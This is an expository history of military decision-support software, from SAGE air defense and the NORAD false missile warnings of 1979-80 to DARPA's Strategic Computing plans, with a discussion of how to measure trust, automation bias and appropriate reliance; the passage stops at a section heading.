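# Hype, trust and adoption in military decision support, from expert systems to language models

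## Decision support, and how to tell whether trust in it is justified

Military decision support is software that informs commanders or recommends actions to them while a person formally decides. American forces have bought it since the 1950s, when air defense computers began to merge reports from many radars into one picture of the sky. During the 1980s the Pentagon paid for expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists. Software for planning and command came next, and language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, followed in the 2020s. Sponsors promised faster or better decisions. Counting users is not enough to check that promise, because of how staffs work and how people take advice.

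### How a staff plans, and where software comes in

The commander of a large force has a staff of officers who do most of the planning. In NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), the work starts with a directive from a higher headquarters. The staff frames the problem and analyzes the mission, including what the higher commander wants, what forces are available, and what stands in the way. It then develops several candidate plans, called courses of action, examines them, often in a wargame where someone plays the enemy, and compares their risks. The commander picks one, and the staff writes it up as a full plan and revises it as circumstances change. The U.S. Army's procedure, described in the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process*, has nearly the same steps.

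In practice, according to Brender's *Risk-Decision Methodology* (2025), staffs are used to preparing one plan as directed, "with two throwaways". This is the impression of one retired major with experience of teaching the Army procedure, not a count. A program that ranks three courses of action adds little if two of them exist only to fill out the briefing.

Software can display a map of friendly and enemy units, predict when a convoy will run out of fuel, recommend one route over another, or assign a battery to an incoming missile. Assigning is the core of battle management, which means tracking forces and threats during a fight and matching weapons or units to the threats. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also lists routing forces, allocating supplies and setting priorities for medical care as current uses.

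Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon can choose its own targets. The American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. Under the definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), such a weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Governments have not agreed on an international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The American one depends on the operator's role, not on how advanced the machine is, so the same drone can count as an autonomous weapon or not, depending on how it is used. Anduril's Altius drone, for example, can recognize and track targets by itself, but its operator reportedly makes the final decision on whether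 to attack, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

Decision support is hardest to distinguish from automated decision-making when a person formally decides but approves whatever appears on the screen. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the phrase has no agreed meaning. According to Just Security, American diplomats at the United Nations defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level of judgment depends on the setting.

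### Written rules and learned text

An expert system holds a set of rules, which programmers write down after long interviews with specialists, and a set of facts about the case at hand. Suppose a fleet staff must pick a ship to search for a submarine, and its program has three rules:

1. If a ship can reach the area within 48 hours and has more than half its fuel, then it is available.
2. If a ship is available and its sonar works, then it is suitable.
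3. If a ship is suitable and has no task of higher priority, then recommend it.

The *Alder* is 30 hours away with 80% of its fuel, a working sonar and no other task. The *Birch* is closer, but its sonar is broken. The *Cedar* is 60 hours away. The program can start from its goal and work backward. To recommend the *Alder* under rule 3, it must establish that the ship is suitable, so it checks rule 2, then rule 1, then the facts. The *Alder* meets every condition, but the *Birch* fails at rule 2 and the *Cedar* at rule 1.

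MYCIN, a medical program for diagnosing infections, worked backward in this way. Martin (1986), in *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems Technology*, a review for the U.S. Air Force, describes how a doctor could ask "why" at any point and see the rule the program was trying to apply. Martin thought pilots would accept expert systems in the cockpit only if they could get explanations too.

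Now suppose that the *Alder*'s sonar operators went ashore yesterday with food poisoning. The sonar works and no rule mentions operators, so the program still recommends the *Alder*. Asked why, it accurately lists three rules, each correctly applied, but the advice is bad. An officer will send the ship unless they have read the sick list. The programmers can add a fourth rule about crews, but then someone finds another gap. Collecting rules is also slow. According to Martin, it took about 15 person-years for DENDRAL, an early program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. The Navy's FRESH system took on ship assignment for the Pacific Fleet in the 1980s.

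(Some writers of that decade kept "decision support system" for programs that let a manager query data and mathematical models, and set expert systems apart because they encoded judgment. The wider sense used here covers both, and language models as well.)

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, trained on huge amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language. Nobody writes its rules by hand. One model can summarize an intelligence report, draft an order and propose three ways across a river, whereas the ship program can only assign ships. Its output might well include an unprompted question about the *Alder*'s crew, because the text it was trained on is full of ships with crews. The output might also include a claim that the *Birch*'s sonar is working again when no message said so. Kahn and colleagues point out that AI errors at present often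 take the form of plausible but false output instead of obvious failure. Asking "why" helps less than it did with MYCIN, because the reply is more generated text and not necessarily a record of the steps behind the advice. An inspector can read the ship program's three rules and notice that crews are missing. With a language model, the inspector has to try cases, and there are far too many possible requests to try them all.

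### Hype, adoption, trust and merit

Hype here means a gap between a promise and a later measured result. If a vendor promises to cut planning time from eight hours to one and a trial finds that planning takes four, the gap is three hours. Enthusiasm alone does not count, and neither does a promise whose result nobody has measured. Some promises are too vague to measure. Martin reports a 1985 forecast by two business authors, Harmon and King, that computers would automate decision making "just as surely as production lines". They gave no quantity and no date more specific than the coming years.

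Even a precise promise about decision support software can concern adoption, trust or merit. Adoption means that people use the software, trust means that they rely on its output, and merit means that it improves their decisions. There is adoption without trust when a headquarters orders its staff to log in to a program and they ignore its advice. Users may also reject a program that has merit. Martin mentions statistical programs for medical diagnosis that may have performed very well but met resistance from users who could not trace why the programs asked a question.

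Measuring a program's merit requires a comparison. In one assessment that Martin cites, the program INTERNIST correctly diagnosed 25 of 43 problems taken from a medical journal, while the physicians who had treated the patients got 28 and the experts who wrote up the cases got 35. These figures don't show whether the physicians would have done better with the program's help, which is the result that matters for decision support. Good advice does not guarantee that improvement. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that in many experiments people with an AI adviser have done worse than the AI alone.

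Trust is also ambiguous, because the word covers both an attitude and a behavior. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on people who received advice from AI in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). They warn that a user may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, or may trust it because it tends to agree with them. Questionnaires about confidence are therefore weak evidence of what people do. The useful standard is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's sound advice and rejecting its wrong advice.

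One way to miss that standard is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Sending the *Alder* to sea with the sick list on the desk would be an error of commission. The bias also includes errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Kahn and colleagues, who ran an experiment on the bias with West Point cadets, cite an earlier review in which people made more such errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better machine can leave its users less ready for the cases it gets wrong. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, where people reject a program's advice in favor of their own judgment even when the program is more reliable.

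### Three crews and one hundred recommendations

Suppose a program gives three crews the same 100 recommendations, of which 90 are sound and 10 are wrong. Suppose also that a crew always does the right thing after rejecting a wrong recommendation, and never does after rejecting a sound one.

| | Crew A | Crew B | Crew C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 100 | 60 | 87 |
| Sound ones rejected (of 90) | 0 | 36 | 5 |
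| Wrong ones rejected (of 10) | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong ones acted on | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 90 | 58 | 93 |

Crew B is no better than Crew A at telling sound advice from wrong, although it looks more careful because it rejects 40 recommendations and avoids four of the errors that A makes. It rejects 40% of the sound advice and 40% of the wrong advice, so it could have done as well by choosing at random. Crew A does not discriminate at all, and one in ten of the recommendations that either crew accepts is wrong. Crew C does discriminate, rejecting 80% of the wrong advice and under 6% of the sound advice.

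Blind doubt can still help if acting on bad advice does far more harm than ignoring good advice. Compared with Crew A, Crew B avoids four bad actions but misses 36 good ones, so it does better only if a bad action does more than nine times as much harm as a missed good one. Crew C does better than Crew B whatever the ratio.

People can follow a machine's advice too often or too seldom, and they can fail to tell its good advice from its bad. Guo and colleagues offer a way to separate these two problems. A simplified version compares B with a crew that also accepts 60 recommendations but chooses them perfectly. That crew rejects all 10 wrong recommendations and, to reach 40 rejections, 30 sound ones, so it makes 70 correct decisions. B makes 58. Of B's 42 mistakes, 30 come from rejecting too much and 12 from choosing badly what to reject. They call the second part discrimination loss. Their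 full method looks only at cases where the person's own judgment differs from the machine's, and its benchmark is an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information but doesn't know everything.

A headquarters that counted log-ins or queries would see no difference between the three crews, since each received 100 recommendations. Their acceptance rates differ, at 100%, 60% and 87%, but rank A above C. A crew that rejected 13 recommendations at random would also have an 87% acceptance rate, and on average it would act on about nine of the ten wrong ones. Researchers often measure the share of decisions in which people agree with the advice and the share in which they switch to a new answer after seeing it. Raees and Papangelis make the same objection to both measures, that they don't take account of whether the advice was right.

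To settle the matter, we would also need to know which recommendations were sound and what the crew would have done without the program. If a crew alone would have made 95 correct decisions, even C did worse with the program. If it would have made 70, A and C did better with the program and B did worse. Experimenters can record both things, and in 20 of the 22 studies participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. A staff at war can rarely find out how the plan it rejected would have turned out. But 20 of the 22 studies used novices, which is a weakness for military purposes.

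### From demonstration to service

In a demonstration, the developer or sponsor chooses the conditions. A demonstration can show that an idea works at all, which is useful to know early on. But a developer who picks 20 cases from the 90 where the program's recommendation was sound will show 20 successes in a row, even though the same program led Crew A into ten errors.

An operational test is a trial by ordinary users under realistic conditions, judged by someone other than the developer. The U.S. Code defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users, together with an evaluation of the results. For major programs, another section bars the contractor's employees from helping conduct the test unless they would also support the system in combat.

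Congress and the Pentagon had to impose the separation between testers and developers. According to the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, test agencies were often subordinate to the organizations that developed the new systems, and their results almost never went straight to decision makers. In 1971 Congress required the Pentagon to report operational test results to it, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the services to give the work to commands independent of the developers. A civilian Director of Operational Test and Evaluation now oversees the system. Under the procedure in the Defense Acquisition University's *Test and Evaluation Guide* (2016), the director must report on a major program before it goes beyond low-rate initial production, meaning the first small batches. That checkpoint suits aircraft and missiles better than software, because software isn't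 produced in batches and its makers can change it every week.

The test office may also lose two-thirds of its funds under the Pentagon's 2026 budget request, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June of that year, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed that the same office check whether autonomous weapons and military AI work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The committee's draft would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. The repository could provide some of the information missing from usage counts if crews reported the bad advice they caught as well as the bad advice they followed.

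Transition, the move from a research prototype to a funded, maintained system in operational use, takes more than passing a test and depends heavily on money and ownership. A research agency usually pays for the prototype. The developers may then install it in a test bed, a copy of the working environment that uses real data but where mistakes affect no operation. If the users want to keep it, one of the armed services has to find a budget, name an office to run it, train people and connect it to working networks. That service then has to keep paying, because ships change and rules go out of date.

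In the mid-1980s few expert systems had got past the prototype stage. Martin tabulated a 1985 catalogue of 179 of them and found that 52.2% were research prototypes and 29.8% were demonstration prototypes. Only nine, or 5%, were on sale. The catalogue covered medicine, chemistry and law as well as military science. It described a young field at a single point in time, so it cannot show how many of the prototypes later reached users. Interest was well ahead of use, though. Of 128 articles on artificial intelligence that Martin counted in an index of business periodicals, 63 had appeared in 1985 alone.

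## Air defense and warning computers, 1950s to 1980

A generation before expert systems, the Air Force built SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a continental network meant to find Soviet bombers and direct weapons against them. Its computers were successors to an experimental machine from a university laboratory. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and by late 1950 the United States was building 75 radar stations. According to McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE*, the Air Defense Command's official history, some critics still expected the defenses to stop only 5% to 30% of attacking bombers, judging by the Second World War and later exercises.

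### SAGE, from radar echo to interceptor

An interception began with a radar echo. Equipment at the radar site turned the echo into digital coordinates and sent them over telephone lines to a direction center, a concrete blockhouse with a pair of IBM computers. A computer there merged reports from many radars into tracks, each showing the path of one aircraft, and displayed them on screens. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* describes how an operator could ask for information about a track and use a light gun, a pointing device held against the screen, to give it an identification number.

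Officers decided whether an aircraft was hostile, whether to attack it and which weapon to use. The center then managed the battle by sending orders to a fighter squadron or a missile battery. It could also send steering data straight to a fighter's autopilot. According to an account carried by Pocket, the pilot took control only when the target came within range of the plane's own radar, then fired and returned control to the autopilot for the flight home.

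In the summer of 1952, about 30 scientists reviewed the work of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which was developing the system. McMullen reports that they estimated existing and planned defenses would destroy at most 20% of the attackers, and hoped that a concentrated effort and some expected breakthroughs would raise this to 60–70%. The estimate covered a whole package that included a radar line across Canada and better fighters and missiles as well as the computers. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force Chief of Staff, thought a defense that stopped 25% would be highly capable and that spending large sums to improve on it would take money from the bomber force. The Air Defense Command, the future user, wanted automation but had preferred a simpler system from the University of Michigan, based on British equipment, that it hoped to have by 1955. The Air Force dropped the Michigan system in May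 1953 "for reasons which will not be enumerated here".

The command's staff had doubts about the draft plan for SAGE, too. In late 1954 some of them suggested finishing the first five sectors and one higher headquarters, and testing these for a reasonable period before building the rest. The command rejected this because it would leave too little time to install the whole network. In 1956 Lincoln Laboratory admitted that the master program was almost a year late because it lacked programmers and computer time. Until IBM could fit a larger memory, the computers in production could follow about 100 aircraft at once instead of the specified 400. Some officers at Air Force headquarters wanted to slow production until the first centers had been shown to work. General Earle Partridge, who commanded continental air defense, fought the delay, arguing that even a degraded SAGE would be far better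 than the manual system.

Partridge may have been right about that, but the schedule slipped. The January 1954 plan called for the first center to be working in January 1957 and the last of 46 in January 1961. The first sector opened in June 1958, and by the end of that year the command expected to finish 29 centers in July 1963. According to MITRE's *The SAGE Story*, the complete system had 24 direction centers and three combat centers, which served as headquarters above them.

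The Army resisted on other grounds. Lieutenant General S. R. Mickelsen, who commanded its antiaircraft forces, refused to let SAGE assign targets to individual missile batteries. He argued that jamming or broken communications could disable SAGE, and that the batteries needed to be able to switch targets in moments. Partridge replied that two separate control systems would waste weapons and money. In June 1956 the Secretary of Defense gave SAGE control of all the weapons, but let the Army keep its own computer system, Missile Master, to pass on the commands. The two systems sent data at different speeds, so engineers had to develop a converter. Mickelsen had a serious point about how SAGE might fail in a war, but the Army also had its own control system to protect, and no trial had yet shown which arrangement worked better.

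The 1954 plan put the cost of the 46 direction centers at $1.128 billion. Two years later the Air Force told Congress that the telephone lines alone might cost $200 million a year, an estimate that a new bulk rate cut to $148 million. MITRE, a company founded to work on SAGE, says the system ended up costing more than the Manhattan Project.

Large exercises came closest to testing whether SAGE could help intercept bombers as promised. In the Sky Shield exercises of 1960 to 1962, American and British bombers flew mock raids on North America while civilian aircraft stayed on the ground, and many of the bombers got through. The raids tested radars, fighters and crews together with the computers, so the results can't show how much SAGE itself added compared with manual plotting by the same crews.

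By the time SAGE was fully operational in 1963, the main threat came from missiles, which it could not stop. The commander of the Air Defense Command had suggested in October 1952 that planners redirect the automated system toward missiles. In November 1958 the command asked for new computers in hardened underground centers because a Soviet missile could destroy SAGE's blockhouses, but construction of the original network continued.

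### Safeguard and the first argument about software

Stopping a missile takes the same steps as stopping a bomber, but they must be completed within minutes. In March 1969, President Nixon proposed Safeguard, a system of radars, computers and nuclear-armed interceptors intended mainly to protect American missile silos. That August, the Vice President's tie-breaking vote saved it in the Senate.

Most of the scientific dispute concerned radars, decoys and the number of silos that would survive an attack. Computer Professionals Against ABM (antiballistic missiles), led by the programming textbook author Daniel McCracken, raised concerns about the software. The group argued that the programs would be extraordinarily complex and would have to work the first time, although nobody could test them under realistic conditions without a nuclear war. It was still campaigning two years later, when it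 put out *Organization of Computer Experts Calls ABM Project a Dangerous Mistake* (1971).

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had worked on SAGE and later directed the Pentagon's computing research, developed the argument in a 1969 essay, "Underestimates and Overexpectations". Planners underestimated the time and money that big programs needed, and they expected too much of the result. Military command systems had a record of both errors. Licklider thought complex software could become dependable if its makers developed it step by step, tested it at length, and then ran it more or less continually where mistakes did little harm. Air defense crews had real aircraft to track every day and could find many faults that way. Safeguard's crews would be able to practice on satellites and test shots, but a real attack, which they might face only once, could involve hundreds of warheads and decoys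 arriving amid nuclear explosions.

Supporters of the system found it easy to dismiss such warnings as pessimism, according to a talk by the historian Rebecca Slayton that Kanakia describes in *Who Speaks for Science?* Slayton also explains that computing experts did not yet have the standing of established scientists. Officials could also cite advice that the public was not allowed to read. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, cited a confidential review of Safeguard by the O'Neill committee. The physicist Sidney Drell, a member of the committee, protested that Foster's remarks credited it with recommendations it had never made. The dispute opens a chapter on misrepresented expert advice in *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel.

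The builders completed one Safeguard site, in North Dakota. It became fully operational at the beginning of October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to close it. By then a treaty had limited the number of interceptors, and Soviet missiles with several warheads each could overwhelm a single site. Engineers had finished the software, but it never faced an attack, so the critics' main prediction, that it would fail in one, was never tested.

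### One computer for every headquarters

From 1962 the Pentagon tried to connect the services' separate command posts, sensors and communications in the Worldwide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS). *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (Pearson, 2000) devotes a chapter to three early failures. In June 1967, for example, orders to move the intelligence ship *Liberty* away from the Egyptian coast did not reach it before Israeli forces attacked.

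Standard computers were supposed to help, and in 1971 Honeywell won the contract to supply them. The following year the Air Force transferred John Bradley, an experienced computing professional, to the Defense Communications Agency to supervise tests of a prototype network linking the machines. Bradley concluded that the Honeywell computers were out of date and too unreliable to warn of a missile attack. His supervisors criticized him, then had him transferred and eventually dismissed.

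In 1977 several commands used the network in an exercise called Prime Target 77. Evaluators counted how often attempts to use it ended abnormally, and such failures were common. Because the users were ordinary headquarters staff, the exercise was closer to an operational test than a demonstration. The evaluators measured whether the computers stayed connected. The question of whether the information would have improved a commander's decisions hardly arose while the connection kept failing.

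Bradley's treatment is a single case, but the technical complaint soon had official backing. In 1979 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, criticized the WWMCCS computer program for its management and for being unresponsive to operational needs, and recommended that Congress consider withholding its funds. Honeywell generally agreed with the findings and suggested modifications to machines already in the field. *U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'* (1981), a newspaper story in The Press, quoted officials who said the system had failed in every recent military crisis. The story also noted that GAO had given few details, so the claim is hard to check.

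The standard computers did the clearest damage at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado that warns of attacks on the continent. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff decided that NORAD must use them in its new warning system, known as 427M. NORAD protested that the computers did not fit its work. They were not designed to keep up with events in real time, so programmers had to write complicated extra software. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), this cost almost $3 million a year, nearly a quarter of NORAD's software resources. NORAD put off 49 requirements for missile warning because the computers lacked capacity, and it tracked most of the more than 4,000 objects in space with less accurate methods than planned.

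The 427M system was due in 1976. In 1981 NORAD expected it to reach initial operational capability that November, and the Air Force's Inspector General put the overrun at $80 million to $100 million. The Inspector General judged 427M a failure by the test of "whether the final product meets the needs of the user". GAO added that the Defense Department now routinely fitted users' needs to a particular type of equipment when it bought computers. The Air Force had accepted the deficient system in September 1979, and the first of the well-known false warnings came two months later.

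### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

NORAD relied on data from satellites, which detected the heat of a missile's engine, and radars, which then picked up the missile itself. One of the radars was left over from Safeguard. Data on missiles launched from submarines also went directly to the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, and to two Pentagon command posts. Duty officers discussed doubtful signals in a conference call. If the threat seemed possible, a second call brought in more senior people, and a third would have included the president.

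Such calls were routine. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 conferences on possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980. Only four went to the second level, and none to the third. A decaying rocket body caused one of the four, a Soviet training launch another, and computer errors the other two.

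On November 9, 1979, NORAD was testing software on its live warning system when a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the real displays. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the transmission lasted three minutes. NORAD took eight minutes to declare with confidence that no attack was under way. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no launches. NORAD later told Senator Hart that it had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

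According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), test software had somehow crossed into the warning display, and press reports distorted this by blaming someone who had loaded the wrong tape. The inquiry never found out how the software got there. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote to the Air Force Chief of Staff that investigators had been unable to reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. Before the incident, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of funds. Afterward the Air Force paid $16 million for a separate test center.

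The false attack warnings of June 3 and 6, 1980, came from a faulty circuit in the equipment that prepared NORAD's test messages. NORAD constantly sent these messages to the other command posts to check that its lines were open. They had the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The circuit began to replace some zeros with 2s at random, so the false counts included 2, 200, 220 and 2,020.

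The fault had already appeared for six seconds on May 28, when crews recognized it as an anomaly and took no action. At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, the Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles, and soon 200. Within two minutes, the command had ordered its crews to go to their bombers and start the engines. NORAD saw nothing unusual because its own screens received their data by another route and it had no display of the data it was sending out.

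Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different information. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the procedure for the second-level conference was already under way. Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. A software change meant to catch the error had failed to stop it.

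Investigators attributed the fault to a 46-cent chip, but they were not certain, because the chip did not fail again in later tests.

The fault may also explain the best-known story about these alarms. Robert Gates, a former official, writes in a memoir that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning about 250 Soviet missiles, then another about 2,200, and was a minute from waking Carter when a third call canceled the alarm. The National Security Archive placed this in November 1979, but in a later headline it gave the number on the November screens as 1,400. The hour of the call and the figure of 2,200 fit June 3 better, though the figure of 250 does not.

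### What the reviews concluded

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had not been close to nuclear war and that "the total system worked properly" in the sense that people had corrected the machine. They defended the order to start the bombers' engines as a sensible precaution. The confusion that followed worried them more, and they asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that began amid erroneous data.

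The record doesn't show whether crews relied on the computers appropriately, because none of the 147 possible threats was an attack. A crew that dismissed every warning would have been right every time, but appropriate reliance also means accepting a true warning, and no crew had ever received one. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown wanted to make sure that repeated false alarms would not cause people to ignore a real one. The incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers, though not in the people checking them. He promised to be "brutally honest internally" while making the repairs with "a minimum of publicity".

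Several of the repairs were simple. NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings as test messages and installed a display of its outgoing data. The Strategic Air Command had required its duty officer to alert the bomber force at any indication of an attack, before looking at the other evidence on hand. It changed the rule so that, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors.

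The reviewers disagreed about the deeper cause. Hart and Goldwater found that buying a missile-warning computer required the same procedures as buying a payroll computer, and that an upgrade took five to seven years. They wanted an exemption from those procedures. GAO compared 427M's schedule with a typical one and found that the purchase itself had taken the normal 34 months. The delay came afterward, from divided management and the forced use of WWMCCS computers. GAO's evidence is better on this point because GAO followed the program step by step over several reviews. It attributed the false warnings themselves to faulty procedures and too few checks on outgoing messages, not to the WWMCCS computers.

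The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarized by the National Security Archive, thinks that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape let officials avoid asking why the command system was designed so that one small fault could spread. He also thinks the alarms might have gone worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Later GAO testimony, published as *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, gives his view some support. About four years after the alarms, GAO told Congress that NORAD had dealt with the known causes and added backup systems, but still used incompatible computers and still had false events.

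## How DARPA sold the Strategic Computing program, 1981 to 1985

J. C. R. Licklider, who warned in 1969 that planners expected too much of military software, had earlier founded the office at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that paid for much of the country's computer research. In 1981 DARPA had 147 employees and a budget of $576 million. In 1983 it proposed Strategic Computing, a ten-year program to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason, and set deadlines for these abilities. The program had cost about $1 billion by 1993, according to Roland and Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the book but stopped funding it before it was finished.

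### A research agenda and a Japanese rival

In 1979 Robert Kahn, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, became head of the DARPA office that Licklider had once run. He thought three fields were ready for large advances: computer chips, machines with many processors working in parallel, and artificial intelligence. He also wanted to make up for the 1970s, when DARPA director George Heilmeier had demanded practical results from AI researchers and sharply cut speech research after it missed its targets.

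In the summer of 1981 Heilmeier chaired a panel of the Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts who advise the Pentagon. The panel listed 17 technologies that might make a tenfold difference to American weapons. Roland and Shiman report that it ranked fast military chips first, machine intelligence eighth and supercomputers ninth. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, says AI ranked second. Roland and Shiman's account is more specific, and by that account the panel ranked AI respectably but did not treat it as urgent.

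The urgency came from Japan, whose Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced in October 1981 a ten-year project to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers with humanlike intelligence. In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn cited the project as the reason to spend heavily and pointed out that Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade. But Kahn and DARPA's new director, Robert Cooper, visited Japan and came back thinking the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path.

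Congress was much more worried about Japan. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher whose work DARPA had long funded, told a House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable and recommended DARPA as part of the American response. In April 1983 a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat, and urged him to spend substantially more than the $50 million he had requested to start the program. Roland and Shiman conclude that the Japanese threat was the most effective argument for the program in Congress, although it was the one Kahn and Cooper believed least.

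### Kahn, Cooper and two versions of the plan

Kahn wanted to fund what he called the technology base, mostly in universities, and let military uses follow. He could not say in advance what those uses would be, and he liked to compare the question to asking Lewis and Clark to describe what they were going to find. Cooper, who had run a NASA space center, wanted goals, dates and measures of progress. He had also sounded out members of Congress, who told him that a request for $600 million or $700 million needed a clear, hard-hitting case.

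In his 1982 proposal, Kahn expected only one or two military applications to get properly started in the six years it covered. He tried again with a new proposal in May 1983, and DARPA issued the final plan that October.

| | May 1983 draft | October 1983 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Better chips and computers make new military uses possible | Military applications set the requirements for research |
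| Applications | Pilot's assistant, battle management and an underwater vehicle, mainly in a second phase | Pilot's Associate, Battle Management and Autonomous Land Vehicle, from the start |
| AI research | 12 areas | Four areas to begin with: vision, speech, natural language and expert systems |
| Dated goals | For computer hardware, but not for AI | For both |
| Money | $689 million for the first phase, with $130.5 million for applications | $295 million for the first three years, with $48 million for applications |

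Kahn went into the hospital for surgery between the two versions. Cooper gave the plan to Lynn Conway, a pioneer of chip design whom DARPA had just hired to run the program. Her team rewrote it in the offices of BDM, a contractor preparing a bid for the program's support services. Kahn found the new draft "inflammatory". He agreed to supply the missing timelines on condition that the plan named no authors.

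To estimate when breakthroughs might come, Kahn asked computer scientists around the country where their fields could be in five or ten years with enough money. He told them to be ambitious but realistic. Most already had DARPA funding, so they were often forecasting breakthroughs that they would be paid to make. They also knew the work best, so it is hard to see who else Kahn could have asked.

Both versions arranged the program as layers. From bottom to top, the May draft had chips, computer designs, AI, military applications and Kahn's larger goals. The October plan, which DARPA drew as a pyramid, added a layer of networks and shared tools at the bottom and put a broad base of machine intelligence at the top. Kahn expected advances to rise through the layers, but in the final text requirements passed down through them, with the applications determining what the AI had to do, the AI determining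 what computers it needed, and so on.

DARPA changed its budget much less than its argument. Applications had 19% of the money in May and 16% of the first three years' money in October, although DARPA now expected their share to grow quickly in the late 1980s. Kahn had kept most of the funds for research for the time being, and Cooper had a plan he could take to Congress.

### Three applications and their numbers

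Each of the three main services got an application. The Army's was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a robot scout rather than a decision support system. Under DARPA's October 1983 plan, *Strategic Computing*, the vehicle was to cross up to 50 kilometers of country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, find its targets and report back. DARPA estimated that it would need an expert system with 6,500 rules that could apply 7,000 a second. Existing systems averaged 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second.

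The Pilot's Associate, for the Air Force, would take over routine chores, notice early signs of a failing part and answer spoken requests. Each pilot would train their own copy. Monitoring the aircraft's power, electrical and hydraulic systems alone could take several thousand rules, and the computer would have to process them perhaps 100 times faster than existing technology allowed. It would also have to recognize speech through a face mask in noise of up to 115 decibels.

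Battle Management, for a Navy carrier group, came closest to the work of a planning staff. DARPA used the term broadly, to cover much more than tracking threats and assigning weapons. The system would:

- display the forces on both sides and suggest what the enemy intended;
- generate courses of action, simulate each one and explain its likely outcome;
- write and distribute the operation plan once the commander had chosen;
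- compare events with the simulation and warn when the plan needed changing.

DARPA noted that the worldwide command system, WWMCCS, gave commanders data but did not help them generate or weigh options. It estimated that the new system would need 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions per second, and another billion instructions per second to understand ordinary language. The most powerful conventional computers at the time ran 30 to 40 million per second.

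DARPA got such figures by scaling up laboratory experiments. In one, a robot rolled down a university corridor and stopped after every meter to spend 15 minutes computing what was in front of it. To keep up a walking pace, it would have needed a computer about 1,000 times faster. That is a fair estimate of speed, but DARPA was also assuming that the laboratory's methods would work outdoors if they ran fast enough. A faster computer would not stop the ship-assignment program described earlier from sending the *Alder* to sea without its sonar operators.

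The goals for speech recognition were among the most precise:

| Fiscal year | Vocabulary | Speaker | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 100 words | One particular person | Severe noise, moderate stress |
| 1988 | 1,000 words | System adapts to the person | Low noise and stress |
| 1989 | 200 words | Anyone | Severe noise, high stress |
| 1992 | 10,000 words | Anyone | Moderate noise, low stress |

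An outsider could check most of these goals, unlike the usual forecast of revolution. But the list gave no acceptable error rate, so it was unclear whether a system that misheard every fifth word would count as a success. The vision goals were looser, ranging from recognizing "crude objects" in simple terrain in 1986 to reconnaissance in a changing environment in 1992.

DARPA also promised to test at least one application properly, the Pilot's Associate, by measuring how pilots performed on instrumented combat ranges with and without it.

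### Dates for discoveries

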